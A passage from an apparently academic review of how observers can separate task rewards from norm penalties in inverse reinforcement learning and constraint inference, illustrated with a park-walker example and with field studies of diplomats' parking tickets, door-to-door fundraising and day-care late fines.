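Among the learners that ignored the limits, the one with the more flexible reward matched the expert better while the limits were in force but did worse without them, because its reward had more room to absorb the shadow prices. Knowing the limits made a bigger difference than restricting the reward, though this may be partly luck, because many rewards fit when the condition fails and the algorithm may happen to return one close to the truth.

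Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out that checking the condition requires knowing the transitions and the norms' cost functions. An observer can therefore use it to find out how strongly a known norm affects someone, but not to discover an unknown norm.

### Choosing the smallest set of bans

Even with an exact task reward and unlimited data, several sets of bans may fit. Suppose a walker never takes a shortcut that crosses a lawn and then a flowerbed, and no other route crosses either. Banning the lawn, the flowerbed or both would rule out the same route, so all three make her behaviour equally likely.

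Liu and colleagues describe the usual goal as finding the minimum constraint set that best explains the expert's behaviour. This rules out a ban on both the lawn and the flowerbed, and leaves a tie between banning only the lawn and banning only the flowerbed. But parks often forbid walking on both, and the walker's behaviour is consistent with that. If a new gate opens beside the flowerbed, a robot that inferred only the ban on the lawn will walk through the flowers.

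A method that favors few bans is more likely to miss real norms than to infer false ones, but only if the task reward is right. If the reward is wrong, every ban in the smallest set that fits the demonstrations can be false.

### Priors on constraints

Bayesian methods put such preferences into a prior. Liu and colleagues propose a method that describes how permissible each act is with a probability distribution rather than a single number, so an observer can see which estimates are uncertain. They use a Beta distribution, which ranges from 0 to 1, and fit it by balancing the likelihood of the demonstrations against the distance from the prior. But where several constraints fit the demonstrations equally well, the demonstrations can't correct a bad prior.

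Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, infer penalties instead of bans. They write the total reward as a known nominal reward plus an unknown penalty. In one test, a point moves towards a target and should avoid an orange region and, above all, a red one. The true weights are:

| Feature | Nominal reward (known) | Penalty (unknown) |
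|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the target | 1 | 0 |
| In the orange region | 0 | −10 |
| In the red region | 0 | −100 |
| Target not yet reached | −1 | 0 |

The data are rankings of demonstrations. A person sorts the demonstrations into good, bad and very bad, and says roughly how large the gaps between the groups should be, because an ordinary ranking wouldn't show how much worse the red region is. The algorithm then randomly changes which features carry a penalty and how large the penalty is. It keeps every change that makes the rankings more likely and some that make them less likely.

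We can learn a good deal about the total reward from the rankings, including how bad violations are, which a record of perfect compliance can't show. But the division of that total into task reward and norm penalty comes from the two zeros in the nominal column. If the designer had entered −5 for the orange region, a penalty of −5 would give the same total of −10 and fit the rankings equally well.

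A prior can also work well because it happens to suit the case. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour compared two bounds for learning rewards from limited data, one on the sum of the absolute values of the weights and one on the sum of their squares. The first gave rewards much closer to the truth, whether or not the learner knew the limits. They attribute this to the fact that the first bound favors rewards that are zero almost everywhere, and the true reward was zero in 34 of the 36 cells. That bound would have been a worse match for a reward with small nonzero values in every cell.

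### Learning without unsafe data

The newest methods still depend on a known task reward. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, want to learn constraints without letting a robot break them during training. Their main method assumes a known, differentiable reward and optimal expert behaviour, and it learns the dynamics from the expert's safe demonstrations.

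The method takes a 24-step stretch of a demonstration, changes the actions at random and uses the learned dynamics to predict the resulting path. It adds up the known reward along that path, plus an estimate of what the agent could earn afterwards. If the total exceeds the expert's, the method treats the path as forbidden and trains a neural network accordingly. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the dynamics and values are exact and the expert is optimal, any such path must break a constraint somewhere, since otherwise the expert would have taken it.

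A second training signal comes from the conditions for an optimum. If a small change in the expert's actions would increase the reward, a constraint must be preventing that change, so the method needs the slope of the reward as well as its value.

In four simulated mazes, the inferred forbidden regions overlapped the true ones by 71 per cent on average (the shared area divided by the combined area), compared with 43 per cent for an earlier method that also learned from possibly unsafe behaviour. On five simulated robot tasks, the new method reduced average violations by 35 to 97 per cent compared with the earlier one, but the robots earned less reward on three of the tasks.

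Zhang and colleagues also replaced the exact reward with a neural network trained to predict it. Average violations rose on all five tasks, including from 54 to 134 steps per 1,000 on the half-cheetah. When the researchers also trained the network to match the slope of the true reward, violations on the half-cheetah fell to 51 steps per 1,000, but three of the other tasks still had clearly more violations than with the exact reward.

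Both networks learned from the true reward, so this test covers small approximation errors but not a missing motive. If the walker avoids the lawn because of hay fever and the assumed reward includes only the time saved, every path across the lawn seems better than the one she took, and the method will label them all as forbidden. It can make the same mistake with a walker who has no such motive but sometimes goes round even though crossing is better and allowed.

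## Separation by comparing agents or tasks under one norm

An observer who doesn't know anyone's task reward can compare people who want different things but live under the same norm, hoping that whatever they have in common comes from the norm.

### What several people have in common

Let $g_i$ be person $i$'s own task reward for an act, and let $c$ be the norm penalty, which is the same for everyone. Each person's total reward is then

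$$R_i = g_i + c.$$

Suppose the observer already knows every total exactly, and three walkers use the park.

| Walker | Task reward for crossing | Penalty | Total reward | Crosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a hurry | 2 | −3 | −1 | 27% |
| In a great hurry | 3 | −3 | 0 | 50% |
| Dislikes grass | −2 | −3 | −5 | 0.7% |

The true penalty is −3, but the obvious estimate, the average of the totals, is −2. The error of 1 is the walkers' average task reward. Watching more walkers makes the average more precise, but it converges to the penalty plus the population's average task reward. That sum equals the penalty only if people's likes and dislikes for the act cancel out.

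A better estimation method can't fix this, because raising every walker's task reward and the penalty by the same amount leaves the totals unchanged. With $N$ walkers, the observer has $N$ totals but $N+1$ unknowns. She can still learn the differences between walkers. The one in a great hurry values crossing 1 more than the one in a hurry and 5 more than the one who dislikes grass. If she learns one task reward from another source, she can work out the penalty and the other two task rewards.

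A dislike that everyone shares therefore looks like a norm. If the park had no rule but wet shoes lowered every walker's reward for crossing by 3, the totals would be the same. A shared liking can also hide a norm. If crossing were worth 2 more to each walker, the totals would be 1, 2 and −3, and we would infer no penalty because their average is 0. Most rules forbid things that many people want to do, so averaging probably underestimates real penalties more often than it indicates penalties that don't exist.

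The penalty may also differ between people. The same fine may be a penalty of 3 for one walker but only 1 for a richer one. If both value crossing at 2, only the richer walker will cross, and an observer who assumes a shared penalty will conclude that the richer walker values crossing more.

### One person with several known tasks

In Amin and colleagues' repeated inverse reinforcement learning, the observer compares one person's behavior across tasks instead of comparing several people. If the observer may choose the known task rewards, she can use them to measure $\theta$, the unknown part of the reward that the person brings to every task.

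In their construction, the person can either stay in her current state or move to a reference state whose reward is zero. She stays in state $s$ if $\theta(s)+R(s)$ is positive, where $R(s)$ is the known task reward, and leaves if it is negative. From each demonstration, the observer learns whether $\theta(s)$ is above or below $-R(s)$, then picks the next $R(s)$ to halve the remaining range of possible values. The observer can do this for all states at once, so if every $\theta(s)$ lies between −1 and 1, ten demonstrations determine them all to within 0.001, however many states there are.

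A park manager could do the same by offering an optimal walker different payments to carry a parcel across the lawn. If she starts to cross once the payment reaches 1, her total reward for crossing without the payment is −1. The manager would still have to split that total into her own reward and the norm penalty.

Often the observer can't choose the tasks. Amin and colleagues then let a learner act on the person's behalf, and the person demonstrates the right behaviour only when the learner does worse than she would by more than $\epsilon$. The learner keeps a set of candidates for $\theta$ in the shape of an ellipsoid and acts on the one at its centre. Each mistake rules out the candidates on one side of a cut through the centre. With $d$ unknown rewards, the number of mistakes is at most

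$$2d(d+1)\log\frac{4\sqrt d}{\epsilon},$$

or about 1,065 for ten unknown rewards and a tolerance of 0.1.

A learner can stop making mistakes without having identified $\theta$, since it may have been given only the same task repeatedly. Amin and colleagues also consider a fixed environment in which the learner chooses only the task rewards. How accurately it can identify $\theta$ then depends on how differently the available policies divide the person's time among the states.

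### When no shared penalty exists

If the norm is a penalty subtracted from reward, the agents or tasks share that penalty, even though the observer can't determine it. But there may be no shared penalty if the norm is a limit on behavior. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove this second claim in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, using an example with one state and two actions.

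Suppose a park lets each visitor take the lawn on at most half of mornings and the path on at most half. The only way to comply is to take each exactly half the time. One walker values the lawn and the path equally, while another values the lawn 1 more than the path. An optimal agent mixes two options only when they are worth the same, so an observer who explains the walkers' behaviour with penalties instead of limits must make both options equally attractive to each walker. The penalties must then be equal for the first walker, but the lawn's penalty must be larger by 1 for the second. No single penalty function can do both, even though the observer knows both task rewards (their Proposition 2).

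The shadow price of a limit depends on how much a person wants to exceed it, so people under the same limit can have different shadow prices.

Their Proposition 1 shows that even a reward learned from a single constrained agent can be unsafe. As with the optimal walker under the quota, any reward that makes the half-and-half policy optimal also makes it optimal to cross every morning, which breaks the rule. The example doesn't apply to a soft-optimal learner, because it would split its mornings evenly between two equally good options.

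### Staying within what others have done

Lindner and colleagues propose building a set of policies that the norm is certain to allow, then searching that set for the best policy for a new task. Their method doesn't separate task rewards from norms.

The method describes each demonstrator's policy by its discounted totals of certain features, such as time spent speeding. It assumes that every demonstrator kept within the limits and that each norm's cost is a weighted sum of the features, with unknown weights. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected cost of a policy and $B$ the limit. If $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ both respect the limit, then so does a policy $\bar\pi$ whose feature totals are a weighted average of theirs:

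$$J(\bar\pi)=\lambda J(\pi_1)+(1-\lambda)J(\pi_2)\le B.$$

The safe set is therefore the convex hull of the demonstrators' feature totals, meaning every weighted average of them. The guarantee holds even if the demonstrators' rewards are unknown and their behavior isn't optimal. Lindner and colleagues also prove that no larger set is certain to be safe, because for any policy outside the hull, some limits fit all the demonstrations but forbid that policy.

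Suppose the only feature is how often someone crosses the lawn, and the three walkers are all within the park's quota. A robot could cross on anywhere between 0.7 and 50 per cent of mornings. The observer can't tell whether a rule or the walkers' own wishes kept them at or below 50 per cent. If it was their own wishes, the robot is more cautious than it needs to be but doesn't break a rule.

We can infer more about the norm if the demonstrators are exactly optimal and their rewards are weighted sums of the same features. Suppose one walker never crosses and another crosses on 75 per cent of mornings. The first walker shows that never crossing is allowed, so the second must like crossing at least as much as going round. Unless she is indifferent, she would cross every morning if she could, so the norm must forbid crossing on more than 75 per cent of mornings. This argument fails for a soft-optimal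 walker, who may cross at that rate because crossing is worth 1.10 to her. But if many walkers with different destinations all cross at exactly that rate, a shared limit explains this much better than the walkers all happening to like crossing equally.

The safe set also grows with the number of demonstrators. If they are optimal and their rewards come from the same distribution as the new tasks, the expected loss from staying inside the hull shrinks to zero. This can take many demonstrations, because the number needed depends on how many corners the true safe set has, which can rise steeply with the number of features. Lindner and colleagues extend the result to noisy demonstrators, but in their proof they treat a probability density at a corner as a probability. With noisy demonstrators, the loss probably still approaches zero without reaching it after finitely many demonstrations.

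### Tests against learned penalties

Lindner and colleagues compared the hull with three ways of learning a penalty by inverse reinforcement learning:

- *Average* infers a separate reward from each demonstration and adds the average of these to the reward for the new task.
- *Shared Reward* fits a private reward for each demonstrator and one common penalty, all at the same time.
- *Known Reward* receives the demonstrators' true rewards and fits only the common penalty.

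They point out that averaging implicitly assumes that private rewards are zero in expectation, which was false for the three walkers. Fitting the private and shared parts together doesn't solve the problem. In their maximum-entropy version, every part starts at zero and receives the same updates, multiplied by its own step size. For the three walkers, the shared penalty comes out as −1.5 if the step sizes are equal, −1.94 if the shared one is ten times larger, and −0.46 if it is ten times smaller. No choice of step sizes gives a penalty stronger than −2, although the true penalty is −3.

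The first tests used ten-by-ten grids with 20 goal cells and limits on how often the agent could visit ten cells. Across 100 random seeds, the hull method consistently produced safe policies, and with more demonstrations their reward came close to the highest a safe policy could earn. This held in the original grids, with new goals, and after the researchers removed random movements that had affected a fifth of the agent's steps.

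The three rival methods generally produced unsafe policies. They came closest to safety in the original grids, where *Average* and *Shared Reward* eventually became safe but earned less than they could have. *Known Reward* earned a lot but stayed unsafe, even with the true rewards. Proposition 2 suggests this is because a single penalty may not fit all the demonstrators.

Choosing the best of the demonstrated policies matched the hull method until the dynamics changed, and then it became unsafe. The same policy can visit the limited cells more often under new dynamics, whereas the hull method restricts the visits directly.

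The other tests used a simulated road junction. The rules allowed speeding in at most 20 per cent of steps, driving too close to other cars in at most 20 per cent, leaving the road in at most 10 per cent, and collisions in at most 5 per cent. The simulated drivers had different destinations, and their rewards favoured speed to different degrees. With about 200 demonstrations, the hull method produced policies that drove safely and earned a high reward. When its optimiser couldn't find a policy inside the hull, which happened mostly when the hull was small, the car stood still before the junction and earned no reward.

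Policies from inverse reinforcement learning usually avoided crashes, which reduce the reward anyway, but they broke the speed limit and drove too close to other cars. The simulated drivers liked speed on average, and this shared preference may have cancelled part of the penalty for speeding. Violations became much more frequent on a new task. Lindner and colleagues say this was probably because the penalty was no longer the right size.

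### How varied the tasks must be

*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the observer knows the reward for each task and is looking for one constraint that all the experts respect. The method trains a policy for each task under the current constraint. It then pools the data from all tasks and adjusts the constraint to penalise whatever these policies do more than the experts do. Each task has its own multiplier on the constraint, so Proposition 2 doesn't apply.

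Varied tasks are most useful for ruling out false norms. If a visitor walks to the café every day and never goes through the rose garden, a learner that observes only her may conclude that the garden is closed. A second visitor who walks through the garden to reach the pond shows that it is open. Adding visitors doesn't help if they all avoid the garden.

Kim and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated four-legged ant in a maze. The ant could walk through the walls, but the experts avoided them because each step through a wall carried a penalty. The learner received expert routes for ten tasks with different starting points and goals, but not the true walls. It recovered approximately the whole maze when it learned from all ten tasks together, but inferred false walls from a single task that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and then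 averaging them, or taking their maximum, didn't work either.

To identify the constraint exactly, the tasks must be far more varied. Kim and colleagues set the limit at zero and treat each expert's occupancy measure $\rho_i$ as a point in space. If two experts both reach the limit, the cost function $c^*$ satisfies

$$\sum_{s,a}\big(\rho_i(s,a)-\rho_j(s,a)\big)\,c^*(s,a)=0.$$

Each new expert adds an equation of this kind. Their Lemma 3.2 requires as many experts as there are state-action pairs, which would be 500 in a ten-by-ten grid with five actions. Every expert must be optimal and must have wanted to do something that the norm prevented. No expert's occupancy measure may be a mixture of the others'.

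Contrary to the lemma, these differences alone don't quite determine the cost function up to scale. Every occupancy measure sums to the same number, so the equations still hold if the same constant is added to the cost of every act. The observer also needs the known limit to rule out such a constant.

Kim and colleagues consider exact identification too strong a goal, since a robot needs to know the constraint only where its tasks might lead it. If tasks are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, the number of tasks needed for a good average result grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints, but with the square of the task length. The guarantee covers only the average over tasks from the same distribution, so a robot may still do badly on an unusual task.

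The method also relies on the assumed rewards. If one task's reward is wrong, data from the other tasks can partly correct the error, but not if all the assumed rewards omit the same motive.

Kim and colleagues object that the hull method only lets a learner replay mixtures of what experts have done, so it may do very badly on a new task. The driving tests are partial evidence against this, since the method learned from drivers who turned left or right and then drove straight on safely. But the researchers had restricted the features to speeding, distance, collisions and leaving the road. If they had included the driver's direction, every demonstrator's total for going straight would have been zero, and the hull would have excluded driving straight. The method therefore relied on the researchers' knowledge that the norms had nothing to do with direction, which it did not learn by comparing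 drivers.

### Inferring norms from acts against self-interest

Other methods look for explicit rules. In Oldenburg and Tan's simulation, where agents live beside an orchard and a river, a newcomer infers norms when the others appear to act against their own interests. It considers 68 possible norms, such as "if a cell holds an apple and isn't your property, don't move there", and gives each a starting probability of 5 per cent. After each step it updates the probability of every norm $\nu$ by Bayes' rule:

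$$P_{\text{new}}(\nu)\ \propto\ P_{\text{old}}(\nu)\prod_j \pi(a_j\mid s,\nu),\qquad \pi(a_j\mid s,\nu)\propto \exp Q^\nu(s,a_j).$$

Here $a_j$ is what agent $j$ did, and $Q^\nu$ is the value the newcomer calculates for that act if $\nu$ is in force.

To calculate these values, the newcomer must know what the others want. It assumes that an apple gives every agent a reward of 1 and that each action reduces reward by 0.01, which is true in the simulation. It also assumes that the others know the norms with certainty. The agents have different roles but the same basic desires, which the newcomer assumes it knows, so the method belongs partly with those that take the task reward as known. The newcomer gathers evidence faster by watching several agents, and its assumption that they want apples lets it interpret that evidence.

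In a simplified example, an agent can take a neighbour's apple or leave it, and breaking the norm carries a penalty of 1. Without the norm, the agent leaves the apple 27 per cent of the time. With the norm, the two options are worth the same, so the agent leaves it half the time. Each apple left multiplies the odds that the norm exists by 1.86, so ten in a row raise the probability of the norm from 5 to above 95 per cent.

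Now suppose that there is no norm, but apples on other people's land are sour and worth nothing to anyone. Agents will again leave them half the time. A newcomer who thinks these apples are worth 1 will typically be 95 per cent sure that a norm exists after about 50 observations.

In the main experiment, which Oldenburg and Tan ran 13 times for each condition, a newcomer watched three experienced agents for 300 steps. With five norms in force, the newcomer learned most of them in that time, whereas earlier methods that learn by trial and error needed millions of steps. The exception was the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner, in which the newcomer's average confidence reached only 0.4. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to hand over the apples and often failed, so the newcomer tended to conclude that no such duty existed.

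The newcomer also inferred many norms that nobody was following. In the table, *recall* is the share of real norms that the newcomer accepted with at least 95 per cent confidence, and *precision* is the share of accepted norms that were real.

| Norms in force | Precision after 75 steps | Recall after 75 steps | Precision after 300 steps | Recall after 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.57 |
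| 3 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.83 |

More observation raised recall but lowered precision. Some false norms overlapped with real ones. An agent that cleans the river whenever it is 30 per cent dirty also cleans it whenever it is 40 per cent dirty, and the newcomer evaluated each rule separately, so it could accept both. Other false norms described situations that never arose. The newcomer learned that nobody may move when the river is more than 55 per cent dirty, because the cleaner never let it get that dirty.

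The only penalty for violating a norm in the experiments was internal, with no sanctions. Oldenburg and Tan also replaced agents one by one with newcomers to see which norms would survive. A prohibition on taking apples where few were left survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps. Obligations didn't reliably survive even with lifespans of 600 steps, partly because each applied to a single role and a newcomer had few examples to watch.

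In the last experiment, three agents started with no established norms and tried out possible ones while watching each other. They often came to agree on a set of norms, many of them useless. A ban on moving while facing east seems to have emerged in six of the 13 runs. An agent that obeyed such a rule by chance gave the others evidence that the group followed it. This was false at first, but it became true as the others came to believe it and obeyed the rule too.

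## Separation by changing or observing the sanction

A park manager can change how often inspectors come without knowing what a walker wants. If the walker's expected penalty changes while her task reward stays the same, any change in her behaviour must come from the penalty.

### Two levels of enforcement

Suppose crossing the lawn saves the walker time worth 2, and a fine would cost her 6. In spring the inspectors catch half of all crossings, and in summer they catch a quarter. With $\beta=1$, her log-odds of crossing are

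$$2-0.5\times 6=-1\ \text{ in spring},\qquad 2-0.25\times 6=0.5\ \text{ in summer},$$

so she crosses on 27 per cent of spring mornings and 62 per cent of summer mornings.

An observer who knows both detection chances can work backwards from these rates. If $r$ is the task reward and $c$ the cost of a fine, then

$$r-0.5c=-1,\qquad r-0.25c=0.5.$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives $0.25c=1.5$, so the penalty for a fine is $c=6$, and either equation then gives a task reward of $r=2$. For spring alone, $r=-1$ and $c=0$ would have fitted just as well, but they predict she will cross no more often in summer than in spring. Moving some of the penalty into the task reward would change the total in at least one season, because the expected penalty depends on the chance of a fine and the task reward doesn't.

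For any two detection chances $q_1$ and $q_2$ with log-odds $L_1$ and $L_2$, the solution is

$$c=\beta\,\frac{L_2-L_1}{q_1-q_2},\qquad r=\beta L_1+q_1c.$$

The two chances need to be far apart, because the formula divides by their difference. With 100 mornings in each season, the standard error is about 1.2 for the fine and 0.5 for the task reward. If the chance had fallen only from 50 to 45 per cent, the standard error for the fine would be about 6, as large as the fine.

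With more than one state, the method identifies the penalty better than the task reward. A lawful act in each state, such as staying on the path, can anchor the difference between the spring and summer total rewards. The lawful act's reward is the same in both seasons, so the observer needn't guess how much the walker likes the path. Dividing the difference for any other act by the change in the detection chance gives the cost of the fine. But the task reward can still be determined only up to a shaping term.

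### What can go wrong

The calculation assumes that the walker believes the detection chances the observer uses, that the observer knows $\beta$, and that nothing except enforcement changes between the seasons. The table shows what the observer infers when one of these assumptions fails. The true values are still 2 and 6, apart from the change in the last row.

| What is different | Log-odds in spring and summer | Inferred task reward | Inferred cost of a fine |
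|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1, 0.5 | 2 | 6 |
| The walker thinks the chance fell only to 40% | −1, −0.4 | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| She never hears that enforcement has changed | −1, −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Her $\beta$ is 2, but the observer assumes 1 | −0.5, 0.25 | 1 | 3 |
| Wet grass makes crossing worth 1 less in summer | −1, −0.5 | 0 | 2 |

If the walker doesn't hear about the change, the inferred task reward includes the whole penalty, just as it would with one season of data. The manager can avoid this by announcing the new patrols. If she always exaggerates the chance of a fine by the same factor, only the inferred cost of the fine is wrong.

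Using the wrong $\beta$ is also fairly harmless. Kang sets it to one, which halves both numbers in the table, but the observer still correctly predicts that the walker would cross on 73 per cent of mornings without fines. If the observer knows from another source that a fine costs her 6, the same two equations give $\beta$ and the task reward.

A change in the task reward is harder to detect. The observer can correct for it by watching walkers in a similar park where enforcement stayed the same. If wet grass lowers their log-odds by 1 in summer, the observer can add 1 to the first walker's summer log-odds. The observer can also check behaviour at a third level of enforcement. The log-odds should be linear in the chance of a fine, so a 10 per cent chance should give log-odds of 1.4. A point off the line means some assumption is wrong, but a steady drift in the task reward could still produce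 a straight line if enforcement drifted with it.

### Costs that don't change with enforcement

Now suppose the walker would value crossing at 3.5 if no norm applied, but feels guilty whenever she crosses, whether or not anyone catches her. If the guilt costs her 1.5, her log-odds are

$$3.5-1.5-6q=2-6q,$$

exactly as before. The two equations again return 2 and 6, and no amount of further variation in enforcement would reveal the guilt. The calculation separates only the part of the norm penalty that moved. A neighbour's disapproval would stay in the inferred task reward too, if it were as likely in summer as in spring.

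The inferred reward of 2 correctly predicts that she will cross on 88 per cent of mornings if the inspectors leave. But its prediction is too low for a country that has never had such a rule, where she would cross on 97 per cent. The inferred reward still contains an absorbed penalty of 1.5 under the definition of a norm penalty, although some would count the guilt as part of what she wants.

### Diplomats who didn't have to pay

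In *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, Fisman and Miguel (2007) studied a real change in enforcement. Until late 2002, immunity protected United Nations diplomats in New York from legal punishment for not paying parking tickets. Between November 1997 and the end of 2002, they accumulated more than 150,000 unpaid tickets, worth over 18 million dollars. The city then gained the power to take away the diplomatic plates of cars with several unpaid tickets, and made examples of 30 countries.

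Unpaid violations averaged 978 per country in the roughly five years before the change and 11 in the three years after it, a fall of about 98 per cent in the annual rate. The data include only tickets that stayed unpaid for at least 100 days, so some diplomats may have kept parking illegally but started paying. However, a regression that also counts paid tickets still implies a fall of roughly 95 per cent.

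The legal penalty was zero in the earlier period, so the diplomats' behaviour should reflect everything else that mattered to them. Kuwait's mission had 249 unpaid violations per diplomat per year, while the Scandinavian missions had none. If only legal punishment had restrained diplomats, most would have parked wherever they liked. Going from Nigeria's score on a corruption index to Norway's was associated with about 80 per cent fewer violations. The pattern held after Fisman and Miguel controlled for national income and region. It also held for violations late at night and away from the UN, which were probably unrelated to work.

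Fisman and Miguel interpret this as evidence of norms that people carry abroad. It could also reflect sanctions at home, such as a reprimand from the foreign ministry, which immunity in New York doesn't remove. They looked for signs of such sanctions. A search of 504 European news outlets found only 25 stories about diplomats' parking in New York, mostly about the general problem. Early violators didn't leave their posts sooner than others, and a former city official said that missions rarely punished anyone. Fisman and Miguel accept that this evidence isn't conclusive. They also found that diplomats from countries receiving American economic aid committed about half as many violations, other things being equal, and suggest goodwill as the reason. A government that depends on the aid would also have a reason to discipline its diplomats.

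The later period allows a test of whether the penalty simply adds to the other motives. If illegal parking is a small share of all parking, a penalty that is equally severe for everyone should cut every country's violations by the same proportion, so the link between corruption and violations, measured in proportional terms, should stay the same. Fisman and Miguel estimated the link at 0.57 and its change after enforcement at −0.01, and described the relationship as largely stable. But the standard error of the change was 0.28, so the data are also compatible with a link that nearly vanished or nearly doubled.

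Under the same assumption about how rare illegal parking is, a 98 per cent fall corresponds to a penalty of about $4\beta$. The study lacks the data to estimate the matching task reward, because the city recorded tickets but not the occasions when diplomats parked legally.

The calculation also requires the diplomats' other motives to stay constant, and here they changed. Violations fell in September 2001, after the attack on the World Trade Center, with no change in the rules for diplomats. Individual diplomats also collected more tickets the longer they stayed in New York, and the proportional increase was steepest for those from the least corrupt countries. They may have learned that they wouldn't be punished, which is a change in belief about the sanction. Or they may have become less attached to the norm, which would change the part of the penalty that doesn't depend on enforcement.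 We can't tell which from ticket counts alone.

### Households that could avoid the sanction

An experimenter can also leave the sanction unchanged and give people a way to avoid it. DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012), in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, did this with a door-to-door fund-raiser. Someone who gives to a charity at the door may do so to help or to avoid refusing someone face to face.

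Leaving out gifts by mail and what other people give, their model of a person who opens the door and donates $g$ dollars from her wealth $W$ is

$$U(g)=u(W-g)+a\,v(g)-S\max(g_s-g,\,0).$$

The first term is her enjoyment of the money she keeps, and the second is her enjoyment of giving, where $a$ is how much she cares about the charity. Together they make up the task reward. The last term is the social pressure penalty, which is greatest if she gives nothing and disappears once she gives an acceptable amount $g_s$. It applies only if she meets the fund-raiser, so staying away from the door removes the penalty without changing how much she cares about the charity.

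In 2008 the fund-raisers approached 7,668 households near Chicago on behalf of either a well-regarded local children's hospital or an unfamiliar out-of-state charity. Some households had no warning. Others found a flyer on the doorknob the day before that gave the hour of the visit, and some of these flyers also had a box to tick to decline the visit. The flyer should make people who enjoy giving more likely to be home, and people who give under pressure more likely to avoid the door.

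Without a flyer, 41 per cent of households opened the door. That share was 9 per cent lower with the plain flyer and 23 per cent lower with the box. The plain flyer didn't reduce giving, perhaps because some willing donors made sure to be home while some reluctant ones stayed away. The box reduced the share of households that gave by 28 per cent for the hospital and 40 per cent for the other charity. Nearly all of the missing donations were 10 dollars or less.

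Households could have given by mail or over the internet, but only one in the whole experiment did. This counts against the explanation that people wanted to give and merely disliked doorstep conversations. Some households may have taken the flyer as a sign of a bad charity, though DellaVigna and colleagues point out that this doesn't readily explain why only small donations fell.

These results show that many people would pay something to avoid the fund-raiser, but not how much, because someone who finds it easy to be out may leave to escape a trivial embarrassment. To measure how readily people change their plans, the researchers asked another 11,900 households to complete a survey, and varied its length and the payment, which was at most 10 dollars. From both experiments, they estimated that refusing to give was as unpleasant as losing about 3.75 dollars for the hospital and 1.44 dollars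 for the other charity, although the second figure was only marginally significant. They also estimated that half of the donors would rather have avoided the visit.

An observer who took each donation as a sign of how much the donor cared would therefore have counted the pressure as part of the task reward. However, the estimates depend on a detailed model and a fairly small group. According to the trial's registry entry, *The Impact of Social Pressure on Charitable Giving in the United States*, only 1,070 households received the flyer with the box. At the reported rates, that is between 30 and 55 donors.

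The pressure term also isn't purely a sanction. A householder may dread the fund-raiser's disappointed face or her own embarrassment at saying no, and avoiding the door spares her both. The design can separate a cost that arises only in the encounter from a motive that lasts after it. If a householder felt obliged to help sick children and would feel guilty wherever she was, she would have no reason to tick the box.

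### A fine that made parents later

The two-season calculation fails if introducing a sanction changes people's other motives. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) reported what looks like such a case. They followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks. Parents were supposed to collect their children by four o'clock, and when they were late a teacher had to wait. After four weeks, six centres chosen at random began to fine parents 10 shekels per child for arriving more than ten minutes late. The centres dropped the fine twelve weeks later. It was small compared with the monthly fee of 1,400 shekels.

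The averages below come from their data and count late arrivals per centre per week.

| | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine in weeks 5–16 | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres with no fine | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. The other four centres showed no such trend, so the cause is unlikely to be something that affected all parents, such as the time of year.

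The study meets one of the assumptions unusually well, because a teacher who has to wait with a child always notices that the parent is late. The chance of being fined for lateness therefore rose from zero to one. Based on about 34 children per centre and a five-day week, parents were late for 4.8 per cent of pick-ups before the fine and 9.7 per cent during it. The log-odds rose from −3.00 to −2.23, so the formula gives the fine a cost of −0.77, which would mean that parents enjoyed paying it.

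Comparing the fined weeks with the weeks afterwards gives a different answer. Lateness rose again to 11.1 per cent (log-odds of −2.08) after the fine ended, which implies a small positive cost of 0.15. Both comparisons are between a fine and no fine, but the results differ because the other motives were different in week 4 and week 17. The second figure makes more sense, although the rise in lateness wasn't statistically significant.

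In a follow-up, *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) used ten centres again and recorded each family separately. Lateness rose under the fine as before, and this time it rose significantly further after the fine ended. That is what one would expect if the fine deterred parents a little but its introduction had weakened something else that deterred them more.

The families that were already late most often had the largest increases, but the fine didn't necessarily affect them more strongly. Raising everyone's log-odds of being late by 0.77 would take one family from 2 to 4 per cent and another from 10 to 19 per cent.

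Gneezy and Rustichini offer two accounts of what the fine weakened. One is about information. The contract didn't mention lateness, so parents may have feared that the centre would do something drastic, such as exclude the child. Once the centre imposed a small fine, they concluded that this was the worst it would do, and they had no reason to change their minds when the fine ended. On this account, the fine replaced a vague but large expected sanction with a definite small one, and the parents' task reward never changed.

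The other account is about norms. Before the fine, parents may have seen the teacher's waiting as a favour they shouldn't exploit. The fine made it look like a service they could buy without guilt. Explaining why lateness stayed high after the fine was removed takes a further rule, which Gneezy and Rustichini phrase as "Once a commodity, always a commodity." They admit that needing several rules to explain a few facts is unattractive, and that their data can't refute either account.

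Both accounts have the same effect for the observer. In the equations, everything except the fine is a fixed number, but that number went up when the fine was introduced. By the definitions used here, the hidden part of the norm penalty changed, not the task reward. An observer who assumed the recovered number was the task reward would conclude that the act itself had become more attractive.

A large enough fine would deter people, as Gneezy and Rustichini say. In survey experiments that describe the same situation, people say a fine would make them come on time more often. These answers about an imaginary fine are weaker evidence than how parents behaved under a real one, but they are a reason not to assume that fines usually backfire.

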